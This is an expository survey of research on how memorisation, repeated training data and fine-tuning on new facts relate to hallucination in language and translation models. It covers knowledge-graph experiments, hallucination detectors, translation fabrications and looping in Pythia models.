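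Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later, but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on familiar people caused no such drop, so the damage came from adding new names rather than from further training itself. In one run, a model had learned roughly half of the attributes of 120,000 people who had appeared relatively rarely, and extra training on these people raised this to nearly 70%.

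The attention patterns stayed remarkably stable when new names were introduced, so disrupted attention did not appear to explain the effect. The researchers then reproduced the effect in a network with no attention. It had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned to match 8,192 random keys, which stood for names, with 30 possible values. When they added new pairs, the network quickly lost old ones and was slower to learn the new ones. Rehearsing the old pairs helped only partly. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly corrupt the memories in the feed-forward layers.

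The small network shows that attention isn't needed for this kind of forgetting. But its pairs amount to about 1.2 bits per parameter, much more than the transformer had to store, so limited capacity may have added to its forgetting.

### The earlier finding in a pretrained model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a related effect in PaLM 2-S, one of Google's pretrained models. They used questions about real facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To test what the model already knew, they asked it each question 170 times with varying prompts and settings, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

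The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on test questions fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts it learned. Learning a whole training set of unknown facts lowers accuracy by an estimated 8 percentage points or so, while learning a set of known facts raises it by about 7. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions that it had previously always got right. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For example, learning unknown facts about the locations of places made the model worse at naming founders.

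Most of the damage came late in training, from overfitting, and stopping after 5 to 10 epochs largely avoided it. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped. With half of the training facts unknown, this change reduced false answers from 57% of all test questions to about 22% when training stopped early. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, because the model declined some questions it could have answered.

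*Stick to What You Know* (2026), a paper on matching fine-tuning data to what a model already knows, cites other studies that found the same effect in long-form text and in instruction data, the examples developers use to turn a model into an assistant.

### Bergadena and Milan

The main follow-up is *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed level in models trained only on known facts.

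Updating only the feed-forward layers caused almost the same drop as updating the whole model. Updating only attention caused hardly any drop, but the attention-only model also learned just 1% of the new facts. The comparison shows that new facts go mainly into the feed-forward layers. It doesn't establish that feed-forward memories are to blame for the forgetting, because attention might also cause forgetting if it could learn the facts.

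In another experiment, models learned which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the models learned a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they learned a million with random identifiers.

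With 10,000 places and two intermediate kinds of name, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the names became more similar to those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the associative memory of Nichani and colleagues, in which storing "Bergadena is in Greece" also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between "Bergadena" and "Milan". The overlap that gave Eve an answer from Ana's entry can therefore also damage Ana's entry when the model learns about Eve.

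A general shortage of storage does not easily explain the result, because a million identifiers need storage too. The result also counts against the explanation Gekhman and colleagues favoured, that training on unknown facts gives a model the habit of answering without the relevant knowledge. Training on either kind of name should produce that habit equally well. However, a model might learn to guess only about names that look like the ones in training, which would produce the same pattern.

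Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop to about 2 points by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved too far from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

### Erased facts and facts out of reach

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much like the one by Zucchet and colleagues. A model learned to answer questions about 100,000 invented people and was then fine-tuned on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

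They then briefly retrained saved copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of fine-tuning. Questions about other people can't have taught the model these facts, so it must still have stored them. Zucchet and colleagues didn't run this test, but they sometimes saw performance on the original people improve again without rehearsal. Some of the knowledge that seemed overwritten in their model may also have been recoverable.

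Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also found that much of the damage is reversible. They taught pretrained models about invented people, then fine-tuned the models on questions about four attributes. When every training question about one attribute concerned unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when some of those questions concerned familiar people, unless unfamiliar people dominated.

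In these models, attention to the person's name weakened as accuracy fell, and penalising changes in attention reduced the drop. This conflicts with the stable attention that Zucchet and colleagues observed. Their model trained only on biographies, both before and during fine-tuning, which may explain why its attention patterns changed little.

Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar people for the first 80% of the data and familiar people for the last 20%. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar people. Shuffling the same data worked less well. Accuracy also improved on attributes that the last 20% didn't cover, so that part of the training must have done more than reinforce particular facts.

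## Models trained up to 200 times on the same knowledge graph

The biography experiments worked best when each fact came in many different wordings. Hron and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave each fact only one wording. They trained models of five sizes on real facts, each appearing once per epoch, for 1 to 200 epochs. This is the most direct test so far of whether repeating facts in the same wording, which didn't reduce fabrication in the word-pair model, reduces it in a neural network.

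### Facts as triples

The facts came from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of a subject, a predicate (the relation) and an object. A triple might consist of an album, the relation "track" and a song title. Hron and colleagues put a special marker before each part and joined the parts into a string of about 13 tokens, without writing them as a sentence. The models had no grammar to learn, but learning one triple did little to help them learn others.

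The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the ones that represent the vocabulary. Only the smallest data set got 200 epochs:

| Share of the data | Triples | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 million | 1, 2, 10, 20, 100, 200 |
| 10% | 65 million | 1, 2, 10, 20 |
| 100% | about 560 million | 1, 2 |

The longest run on each data set took 520,000 training steps. Each run started from scratch, so a 20-epoch model is not a checkpoint from a 200-epoch run.

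The researchers tested prompted recall on the training triples and on 19,311 triples about subjects that no model had trained on. Because the two groups shared no subjects, a model couldn't, for example, work out someone's age from a birth date in its training data.

### Five per cent wrong after 200 epochs

Larger models and longer training both reduced fabrication about facts in the training data. A model of a given size took 20 or more epochs to get close to its lowest fabrication rate. Developers usually train on ordinary text for one epoch or a few, and at that point these models were still far above that rate. The largest, longest-trained model still gave a false answer about 5% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 1.5% at a temperature of 0.

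A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the remaining errors. At 1 bit per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 exposures, this model could store about 240 bits per triple. Storing a triple's 13 tokens uncompressed takes about 200 bits, if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The smallest model had room for only half a bit per triple, so it could not have learned most of the facts, however often they were repeated.

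Random sampling explains most of the 5%. At temperature 0, the model was wrong on 1.5% of questions, so those questions can account for at most 1.5 of the 5 percentage points. The other 3.5 or more must come from questions it answered correctly at temperature 0. For those questions, a correct answer was the most likely one, but the model still gave false answers some probability, and sampling sometimes picked one.

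*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found that models need many epochs to memorise facts. The researchers trained models with up to half a billion parameters on a table of company records and measured how many facts each could complete with at least 95% accuracy. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models memorised almost nothing accurately. Their capacity rose with more epochs and levelled off at around 1,000. A model given 10% more facts than its estimated limit couldn't learn them all even in 3,000 epochs.

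### Worse on facts outside the training data

At least 50% of every model's answers about unseen subjects were false. Many of these facts, such as birth dates and track names, are arbitrary, but the best models came close to 50%, so a good share must have been guessable. Lu and colleagues also found that models could predict some unseen facts about companies, and that their accuracy depended heavily on the type of fact.

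After a certain number of epochs, further training made the answers about unseen subjects worse, especially at temperature 0. Some answers in the Knowledge Graph follow from general patterns, and the models lost part of their ability to use those patterns as they memorised the training triples. The model that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented people also became overconfident about people it had not seen, but it had no correct answers about them to begin with.

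Uniform repetition therefore reduced fabrication only on questions about what was in the training data. The same model could answer about 95% of one set of questions correctly and more than half of another set incorrectly, and a question's format does not show which set it belongs to.

### More data, more errors

With model size and the number of epochs held constant, increasing the training data from 1% to 10% raised the rate of false answers, even on facts the model had trained on. Each new triple is another fact to memorise, and at 10% the largest model had only about 25 bits of capacity for each. In ordinary language modelling, more text improves a model. Hron and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because ordinary text repeats facts and contains many patterns that don't need to be memorised.

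They add that their best models were about ten times larger than standard guidelines recommend for the amount of training. Getting a model to rarely misstate its training data would therefore take several times more computation than developers usually consider worthwhile, and letting it look facts up may take less. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by extrapolation, estimating that memorising the roughly 15 billion triples in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion-parameter model and 100 epochs. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that recall in their experiments kept improving up to 1,000 epochs, so longer training might reduce the size required.

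### What temperature 0 leaves out

Lowering the temperature can reduce the hallucination rate from 5% to 1.5%, but it also hides some of what a model has learned when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a model has learned all ten tracks on an album and gives each a probability of 10%. If we ask it for a track 16 times at a temperature of 1, it will name about eight different ones on average. At temperature 0, it will name the same one every time. All the answers are correct in both cases, but the answers at temperature 0 don't show that the model has learned the other nine tracks.

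Hron and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question at six temperatures. They defined precision as the share of answers that were correct, and recall as the share of the correct objects that the model named at least once. Lower temperatures raised precision but reduced recall. They warn that training a model to refuse when it is uncertain could similarly make it too cautious.

### Are the last errors the hardest to detect?

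The models kept making errors, so the researchers trained detectors to catch them. They had each model answer every question from its training set five times, labelled the answers true or false, and used 90% of them to train a detector. The best detectors were copies of the model with all their parameters retrained to detect errors. Some detectors judged a complete triple, while others used the model's internal state at each token to find the first wrong token. Hron and colleagues expect the performance of the token-level detectors to be roughly the best that a model could achieve if developers trained it to say "I don't know".

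The detectors were more accurate on larger models, but accuracy is a poor measure when few answers are false. If only 5% of a model's answers are false, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. The researchers therefore switched to the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the detector becomes stricter. By this measure, detection got worse as models grew.

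This measure depends on how many of the answers are false, although Hron and colleagues write that it doesn't. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that a detector that guesses at random scores the share of cases that are positive, which here are the false answers. It would score 0.5 on a model that is wrong half the time, and 0.05 on a model that is wrong 5% of the time. The measure therefore doesn't separate the difficulty of detection from the larger models' lower error rate.

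The same thing happens with good detectors. Suppose one catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, whichever model it checks:

| False answers from the model | Flagged answers that are really false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1.5% | 20% |

The detector is equally good at telling true from false in every row, but its precision falls sharply as errors become rare. Subtracting the random score or dividing by it doesn't correct for this, according to *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. At least some of the reported trend must therefore come from the lower error rate. Larger models' errors may still be harder to recognise, since a well-trained model has presumably stopped making the obvious ones, but this experiment doesn't establish that. Testing each detector on equal numbers of true and false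 answers would have been a fairer comparison.

Another option is AUROC, which isn't affected by the error rate. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used it on seven models answering 500 trivia questions. When low token probabilities were treated as the sign of an error, AUROC was 0.58 for a model with 160 million parameters and between 0.73 and 0.76 for the four models with more than a billion. Errors were, if anything, easier to detect in larger models by this method, while a classifier that used the models' internal states showed no clear trend. However, these models had trained on web text, so many of their errors were probably about facts they had rarely or never seen, whereas all the errors that Hron and colleagues tried to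 detect were about facts in the training data.

Detection also looks much easier when the model being tested didn't generate the false statements itself. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters prewritten true and false answers, and a simple classifier told them apart with an AUROC of 0.95.

The fall in precision is still a problem for users, whatever its cause. When a model is wrong 1.5% of the time, four out of five warnings from the detector in the table would be false alarms.

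### When repetition damages everything else

Two years before the Knowledge Graph experiment, repeated data was thought to harm language models. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens. About 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small repeated sample. When the sample was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well on held-out text as one with 340 to 400 million.

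The damage was greatest at intermediate levels of repetition, as in the later experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a model can't memorise a large sample it has seen only a few times, and that memorising a tiny sample repeated thousands of times takes up little capacity. At intermediate levels, they suspect, the model can memorise the sample but uses much of its capacity to do so.

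A rough calculation shows why training would still lead a model to memorise repeated text at the expense of other text. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token on ordinary text, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated 10% of its training data perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly lower than 2.0, so training favours the change even though the model gets worse at the other 90%.

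Repeated data harmed copying more than general prediction. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book 11 times in a row. Models trained with 3% repeated data did as badly on this as normal models a third of their size, although their loss on ordinary text was no worse than if they had been 15% smaller. In one tiny model trained with 10% repeated data, the probability of completing "Pot" as "Potters" was below 4% at the name's last three appearances in the paragraph, compared with over 97% in a model trained without repetition. The researchers didn't count false statements, but a model that can't copy a name from the text in front of it seems likely to get names wrong when, for example, summarising a document.

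This was selective repetition, and later work suggests that concentrating it on a small sample was part of the problem. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeating fewer examples more often raises held-out loss even when the total amounts of training and distinct text stay the same. When they repeated a whole data set uniformly, a token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102% as much as a fresh one.

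Further epochs were worth less. Chai and Xiong estimate the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

critical number of epochs ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

The largest Knowledge Graph model processed about 10 tokens per parameter in its 200 epochs, which gives a critical number of about 5. Yet models needed at least 20 epochs to learn the triples well. The formula measures how much repetition helps a model predict new text, which depends mostly on patterns that recur within a single epoch. When an arbitrary fact appears only once per epoch, the model has just that one appearance in each epoch to learn it from.

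The effect of model size also depends on the test. Chai and Xiong found that, with a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) similarly reports that repetition harms larger models more. With a fixed set of triples, however, larger models made fewer false statements about them. This task requires the ability to memorise, which is harmful in the fixed-text case.

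### Invented documents and terse fact sheets

Another limitation of the low error rate on the triples is that the test questions had the same format as the training data, including the special markers. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use memorised facts in a different format.

The researchers had GPT-4o invent events and write a structured sheet of facts about each one. GPT-4o then used each sheet to write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents, along with questions about them. The researchers continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on batches made up of 5% this material and 95% ordinary web text. To track verbatim memorisation, they gave a model the start of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. The models almost never did this before the training, or at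 any point for documents held out of it. For documents in the training data, the rate rose over the epochs.

Loss on held-out documents fell at first and then rose. While it was falling, the models were learning things that carried over to other documents, and they got better at answering multiple-choice questions about the events. This happened in fewer than five epochs, before the strongest models could recite every ending. When invented text made up a larger share of each batch (50% or 100%), the researchers saw only verbatim memorisation.

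The fact sheets, the closest thing here to Knowledge Graph triples, gave the worst results. Models memorised them almost immediately but improved less on the questions than models trained on the varied documents. The training set had only about 66 sheets, so the models also cycled through them much faster, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the repetition. Still, the result agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found when each person had a single biography. A model that completes 95% of its triples correctly might do much worse when asked about the same facts in ordinary English.

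The multiple-choice scores also rose for events that the models had never trained on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that the invented events overlapped more than intended, or that the models had learned what events invented by GPT-4o tend to look like. A correct answer in this test therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the event, even though every document is available for checking.

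### Four hundred solutions, 128 times

The experiments with worked solutions in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (February 2026) seem to go further and support heavy repetition in general. A 7-billion-parameter model trained 128 times on the same 400 solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than one trained once on 51,200 solutions, in the same total number of training steps.

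The test problems weren't in the training data, so this result has little to do with recalling facts. Repetition taught the models, among other things, to finish their answers, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, and about 89% after 32.

The correctness of the solutions hardly mattered either. With 16 epochs, models trained only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer scored 40.0% on one mathematics competition, compared with 37.3% for models trained on correct ones. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already had, though they say the cause is still unexplained. By contrast, a model trained 16 times on a wrong birth date would learn the wrong date.

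As held-out loss rose, the models also became more confident in predictions that differed from the held-out solutions. The gains stopped once a model had memorised its examples, and a smaller model with 4 billion parameters then fell from an average score of 29% at 8 epochs to 12% at 128. The researchers didn't measure whether any of the models made more false statements as training continued.

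## Translation models and the sentences they have memorised

Translation models fabricate even though they don't need to recall facts, since the source sentence contains nearly everything they need. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) linked this to memorisation in an early experiment, reported in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained transformers with 42 million parameters on up to 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences.

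A fabricated translation is text that is unrelated to the source sentence, though usually fluent. One model translated a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks as a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Anyone who reads both languages can see this error by comparing the two texts, whereas checking a false birthday requires an outside record.

A translation can be a hallucination even if what it says is true. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) give the example of a German sentence about opening the windows of a hotel room to enjoy the view, which a model translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." That is probably true of many hotels, but it is not a translation of the German sentence. Guerreiro et al. don't count a mistranslated name as a hallucination, because the model has at least translated the right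 part of the source.

### Leaving a sentence out

A model may translate a training sentence correctly because it has memorised the pair or because it has learned German. To separate the two, Raunak and colleagues calculated a memorisation value, which is how much better models do on a sentence when it was in their training set:

memorisation value = average score with the sentence in training − average score without it

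The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the output matches the English sentence in the data. Each of ten models was trained on a random 101,000 of the 160,000 pairs, so a typical pair was in the training data of about six models and missing from about four.

The German "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", paired with "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94. Models that trained on the pair must therefore have scored at least 0.94 on average, and the others at most 0.06. Knowing German doesn't help much in predicting "gobble", since "yum" would be just as good a translation.

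Another pair matched a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" with an English one about a technological problem. Its value was only 0.08, so the models hardly learned this mistake even when it was in their training data. *Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) found the same tendency in five million pairs from five language combinations. Pairs whose two sentences had little in common were still poorly memorised after 100 epochs.

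Text that appears many times also gets a low value, because removing one copy changes little. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to models that only continue text. Unusual texts, such as an article entirely in capitals, scored high, while near-identical stock-market notices scored low. A high memorisation value therefore indicates a rare example rather than a repeated one.

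### One extra word

Raunak and colleagues took the 100 training sentences with the highest values and 100 others at random. They then used a test adapted from *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018). They inserted one common token at the start of a sentence, trying 30 different tokens, and recorded a fabrication if the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. The number of sentences that produced at least one fabrication depended on the score behind the memorisation value:

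| Score | Memorised sentences (of 100) | Random sentences (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching sequences of letters | 51 | 1 |
| Matching sequences of words | 42 | 2 |
| Exact match of the whole sentence | 8 | 4 |

With the first score, the memorised sentences produced 431 fabrications in 3,000 attempts. An affected sentence failed on about 8 of the 30 tokens, so even these sentences were usually translated without fabrication. The researchers also selected only sentences above a minimum memorisation value, and the number of fabrications kept rising as they raised that minimum from 0 to 0.9. The exact-match result is much weaker, and a difference of 8 to 4 could easily be chance.

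The test probably overcounts fabrications in memorised sentences, because it compares the new translation with the old one, not with the source. If adding a word to the source changed the translation from "gobble, gobble" to "yum, yum", the test would record a fabrication. Memorised sentences often have unusual English translations, so a normal translation may look completely different. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, also point out that tests of this type don't directly check whether the output is unrelated to the source. Still, the method does seem to detect some real fabrication. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) reports that internal signs of fabrication found by disturbing the input also helped to detect naturally occurring fabrications.

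### Twenty-one thousand wrong pairs

In their other main experiment, Raunak and colleagues added about 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 normal ones and varied which side of these pairs repeated. They tested each model on the same 21 German sentences, then did the same for translation from English to German. A model trained without the added pairs fabricated nothing on these sentences.

| Source side of the added pairs | Target side | German to English | English to German |
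|---|---|---|---|
| All different | All different | 7 of 21 fabricated | 3 of 21 |
| All different | 21 sentences, 1,000 times each | 9 fabricated, 8 of them copies of training sentences | 2, both copies |
| 21 sentences, 1,000 times each | All different | 16 looped | 10 looped |
| 21 sentences, 1,000 times each | The same wrong sentence each time | All 21 gave the wrong sentence from training | All 21 |

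One test sentence describes an unpleasant situation to avoid in future. The model trained on repeated English sentences output a footballer's comment about a victory. The one trained on repeated German sentences produced "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and continued in the same way. The model trained on repeated pairs translated the test sentence as "that is what she said".

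The looping has a fairly simple explanation, though the researchers didn't test it. If one German sentence appears with 1,000 unrelated English ones, nothing in the German helps to predict the English, so the model can do no better than ignore the source and predict words that are common in English. Translation programs usually search for a highly probable output instead of sampling, which favours stock phrases whose most likely continuation is the same phrase again.

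When the English side repeats, the model learns that a few sentences are likely translations of many different German ones. The set-up made this unusually easy to learn, because the normal pairs came from one collection and the mismatched pairs and test sentences came from another. The model never trained on a correct translation of a sentence from the second collection, so it could learn to fabricate whenever a sentence looked like that type of text. Mismatches scattered among correct pairs from the same source might do less damage.

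Ordinary testing would not have revealed any of this. On a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, the German-to-English model without added errors scored 33.7, the looping model scored 34.0, and the lowest score among the others was 33.3.

The sentence about the technological problem shows that a model may barely learn a mismatch in ordinary data, but a mismatch repeated 1,000 times became a fixed wrong answer. Selective repetition can therefore make a model memorise a falsehood just as it can a fact.

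### Does a memorised sentence attract its neighbours?

In the insertion test, adding a word to the source changed the output for many sentences. The output would have stayed the same if the model also produced memorised translations for similar inputs. Later work by two of the same researchers suggests that the position of the change matters.

Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, examined a model trained on 48 million English-German pairs. They counted a pair as memorised if the model produced the whole training translation when given at most 75% of the source. They found 520 memorised pairs among the roughly 208,000 they tested. Memorisation was nearly twice as common for pairs that appeared twice in the data (0.32%) as for pairs that appeared once (0.17%).

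A translation model can repeat a memorised translation when the source sentence changes slightly, mainly if the opening stays the same. One memorised source sentence was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", whose German translation in the training data leaves out the courses. The model also left them out when the sentence ended in "University Courses" or "Summer Courses". But when it began with "You study" instead of "Why study", the model translated the whole line, including the Spanish courses. Across the memorised pairs, replacing a word near the end left the output unchanged in 52% of cases, compared with 17% for a word in the earlier part and 8% for the first word.

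Adding an exclamation mark to the start of memorised sentences changed the translation for 65% of them, and the new translations were much better on average. In the 2021 experiment, a similar change often made the translation unrecognisable. The larger model had trained on about 300 times as much data, so it could probably still translate well when it didn't produce the memorised answer. The two studies also defined memorisation differently, so they may have selected different kinds of sentence.

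### Fabrications that nobody planted

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins criticised the use of artificial disturbances and errors, and looked for fabrications in normal use. Their model translated 1.3 million held-out German sentences, and professional translators checked 3,415 outputs that detectors had flagged or that looked suspicious. They found 294 fabrications, including 118 with no connection to the source.

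Those 118 outputs contained only 44 different sentences, and just four were exact copies of translations in the training data. This contradicts the idea that they are usually copies, although many of the 44 contained long phrases that appeared often in the training data. The model seems to have assembled them from memorised pieces.

Most of the fabrications were also avoidable. The researchers took 200 suspicious translations, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and used an automatic quality score to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and fabrications fell by two-thirds. The researchers attribute most fabrications to "bad luck" during generation, though those unrelated to the source were the hardest to fix.

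The average log-probability the model gave to its own words was the best detector that didn't need a correct translation to compare against. These fabrications were therefore often low-confidence, however fluent they sounded. The same check would probably miss a wrong translation that a model had memorised from 1,000 copies, because training pushes that translation's probability close to 1.

Small changes to the input are less likely to make larger models hallucinate. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues misspelled words, changed capital letters or inserted common words in English sentences. With these changes, three multilingual models with 418 million to 12 billion parameters produced no fabrications in the five languages with the most training data, and neither did ChatGPT. In languages with little data, the three multilingual models fabricated 11 to 15% of translations on average, even when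 the sentences were unaltered. More than one in eight of the fabrications in Tamil contained toxic text. The same toxic outputs appeared for several unrelated sources, and the researchers found exact matches for them in the web data used to build the training set. This fits the pattern that repeated English sentences produced in the 2021 experiment.

Removing highly memorised sentences from training is not a good remedy for hallucination. When Dankers and colleagues ran an insertion test on larger data sets, fabrications again came more often from sentences with high memorisation values. But models trained without such sentences generally did worse, and in some cases became more likely to fabricate. Memorised sentences seem to help models translate other text, perhaps because they contain rare words and phrases.

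### Training on another model's translations

Developers often train a small translation model on the output of a larger one. Raunak and colleagues warned that this could pass on fabrications. Using an automatic method, they counted 41 suspect translations in the original training data. A model trained without added errors produced 120 when it translated the same sentences, and the model trained with repeated target sentences produced 688. They didn't test their warning by training new models on this output.

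In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) used normal data to compare small models trained on a larger model's translations with models of the same size trained on the original translations. The models trained on the larger model's translations translated better overall but looped 31% more often on average, though the increase varied widely between languages and there was none from Polish to English. They also produced about 14% more of the repeated outputs that the researchers used as a sign of detachment. Briefly retraining the larger model on good examples before it produced its translations reduced looping in the small models by 59%.

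### Models that only continue text

A model that only continues text has no source sentence, so its training data can't contain mismatched pairs in the same sense. It is normal for one opening to have many continuations, as in microgpt's list of names, and for many openings to share one continuation, as with the licence notice in the Linux files. The closest equivalent to a repeated wrong pair is a false sentence that appears many times, such as "Ben lives in Rome", and the reader would have no source text to check it against.

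These models also tend to give the more frequent answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on pairs of prompts that shared most of their words but had different answers, such as "Happy New" followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day". They made one answer between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The rate at which models gave the common answer to the rarer prompt rose in proportion to the logarithm of that ratio, so each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount. This resembles "Rome" displacing "Oslo" after Ana's sentence was repeated, except that here the prompt contained the distinguishing word. Larger models made this error more often, whereas Hron and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors about facts that all appeared equally often.

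Recall of memorised text may be fragile in language models too. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that models recall memorised passages best when the opening comes at the very start of their input. When the opening came later, after other text, recall dropped sharply and the output became repetitive and incoherent. However, *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, found no such sharp drop for the passages its models had memorised most strongly.

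General-purpose language models now do much of the translating, and in well-resourced languages their additions can be very small. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe a model that translated an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch and named North Korea as the owner. The source sentence doesn't mention the country, but the guess is plausible and the rest of the translation is correct. For Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with little training text, *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) still found cases where every translation of a set of medical conversations was fabricated. Many of the fabrications had religious themes, possibly because religious texts make up much of the translated material in these languages.

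## Looping and invention in models of different sizes

The small translation models looped or invented a fluent sentence depending on what repeated in their training data. In models that only continue text, size and length of training also affect which of the two happens. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists of facts and recorded what the models wrote after running out of correct answers. The models invented new answers, rephrased earlier ones or repeated them word for word. The researchers call all three fallback behaviours.

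### Twenty-five planets

One prompt began "The following 25 planets are in our solar system". The model listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then repeated the last four names until it reached 25. Ivgi and colleagues scored this as 8 correct answers, 5 hallucinations and 12 repetitions. All five hallucinations are real bodies that astronomers once counted as planets.

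The main test had 95 questions like this on well-known topics, none with more than 15 correct answers. Each question asked for 25, so even a model that knew every correct answer would run out of them. The models always took the most likely token (temperature 0). An answer counted as correct or hallucinated only the first time it appeared, and as a repetition after that.

The clearest comparison is between the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same way. The larger models gave more correct answers, more false ones and fewer repetitions. The pattern was the same when the prompt didn't specify a number of answers. As size increased, repetitions fell from an average of 16.4 per list to 9.7, while false answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

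Longer training had a similar effect. After its first 2 to 4 billion tokens, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself. Copies saved later in training gave more correct answers and more false ones. Showing Pythia models three short lists that stopped at the right point barely helped. The models still gave more than seven false answers per list on average.

These are counts of false answers, so they don't show that larger models are less accurate. A larger model fills more of the 25 places with different answers, both true and false. Ivgi and colleagues note that earlier work on biographies found that larger models in the same family are generally more precise. The larger Knowledge Graph models also made fewer errors about their training data.

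The researchers also asked about people who don't exist, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. No model declined to answer. New false answers made up about 15% of the output for Pythia models with under a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones. Because every answer to such a question is false, including repeated ones, this increase measures how varied the falsehoods were. A small model that lists four invented titles twice makes as many false statements as a large one that lists eight different titles. Variety still matters because a reader will notice a loop but may well believe a varied list.

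### The order within one answer

The largest Pythia model almost always gave correct answers first, then false ones, then repetitions. Ivgi and colleagues found the same order in every model they tested and report that this order was very unlikely to arise by chance.

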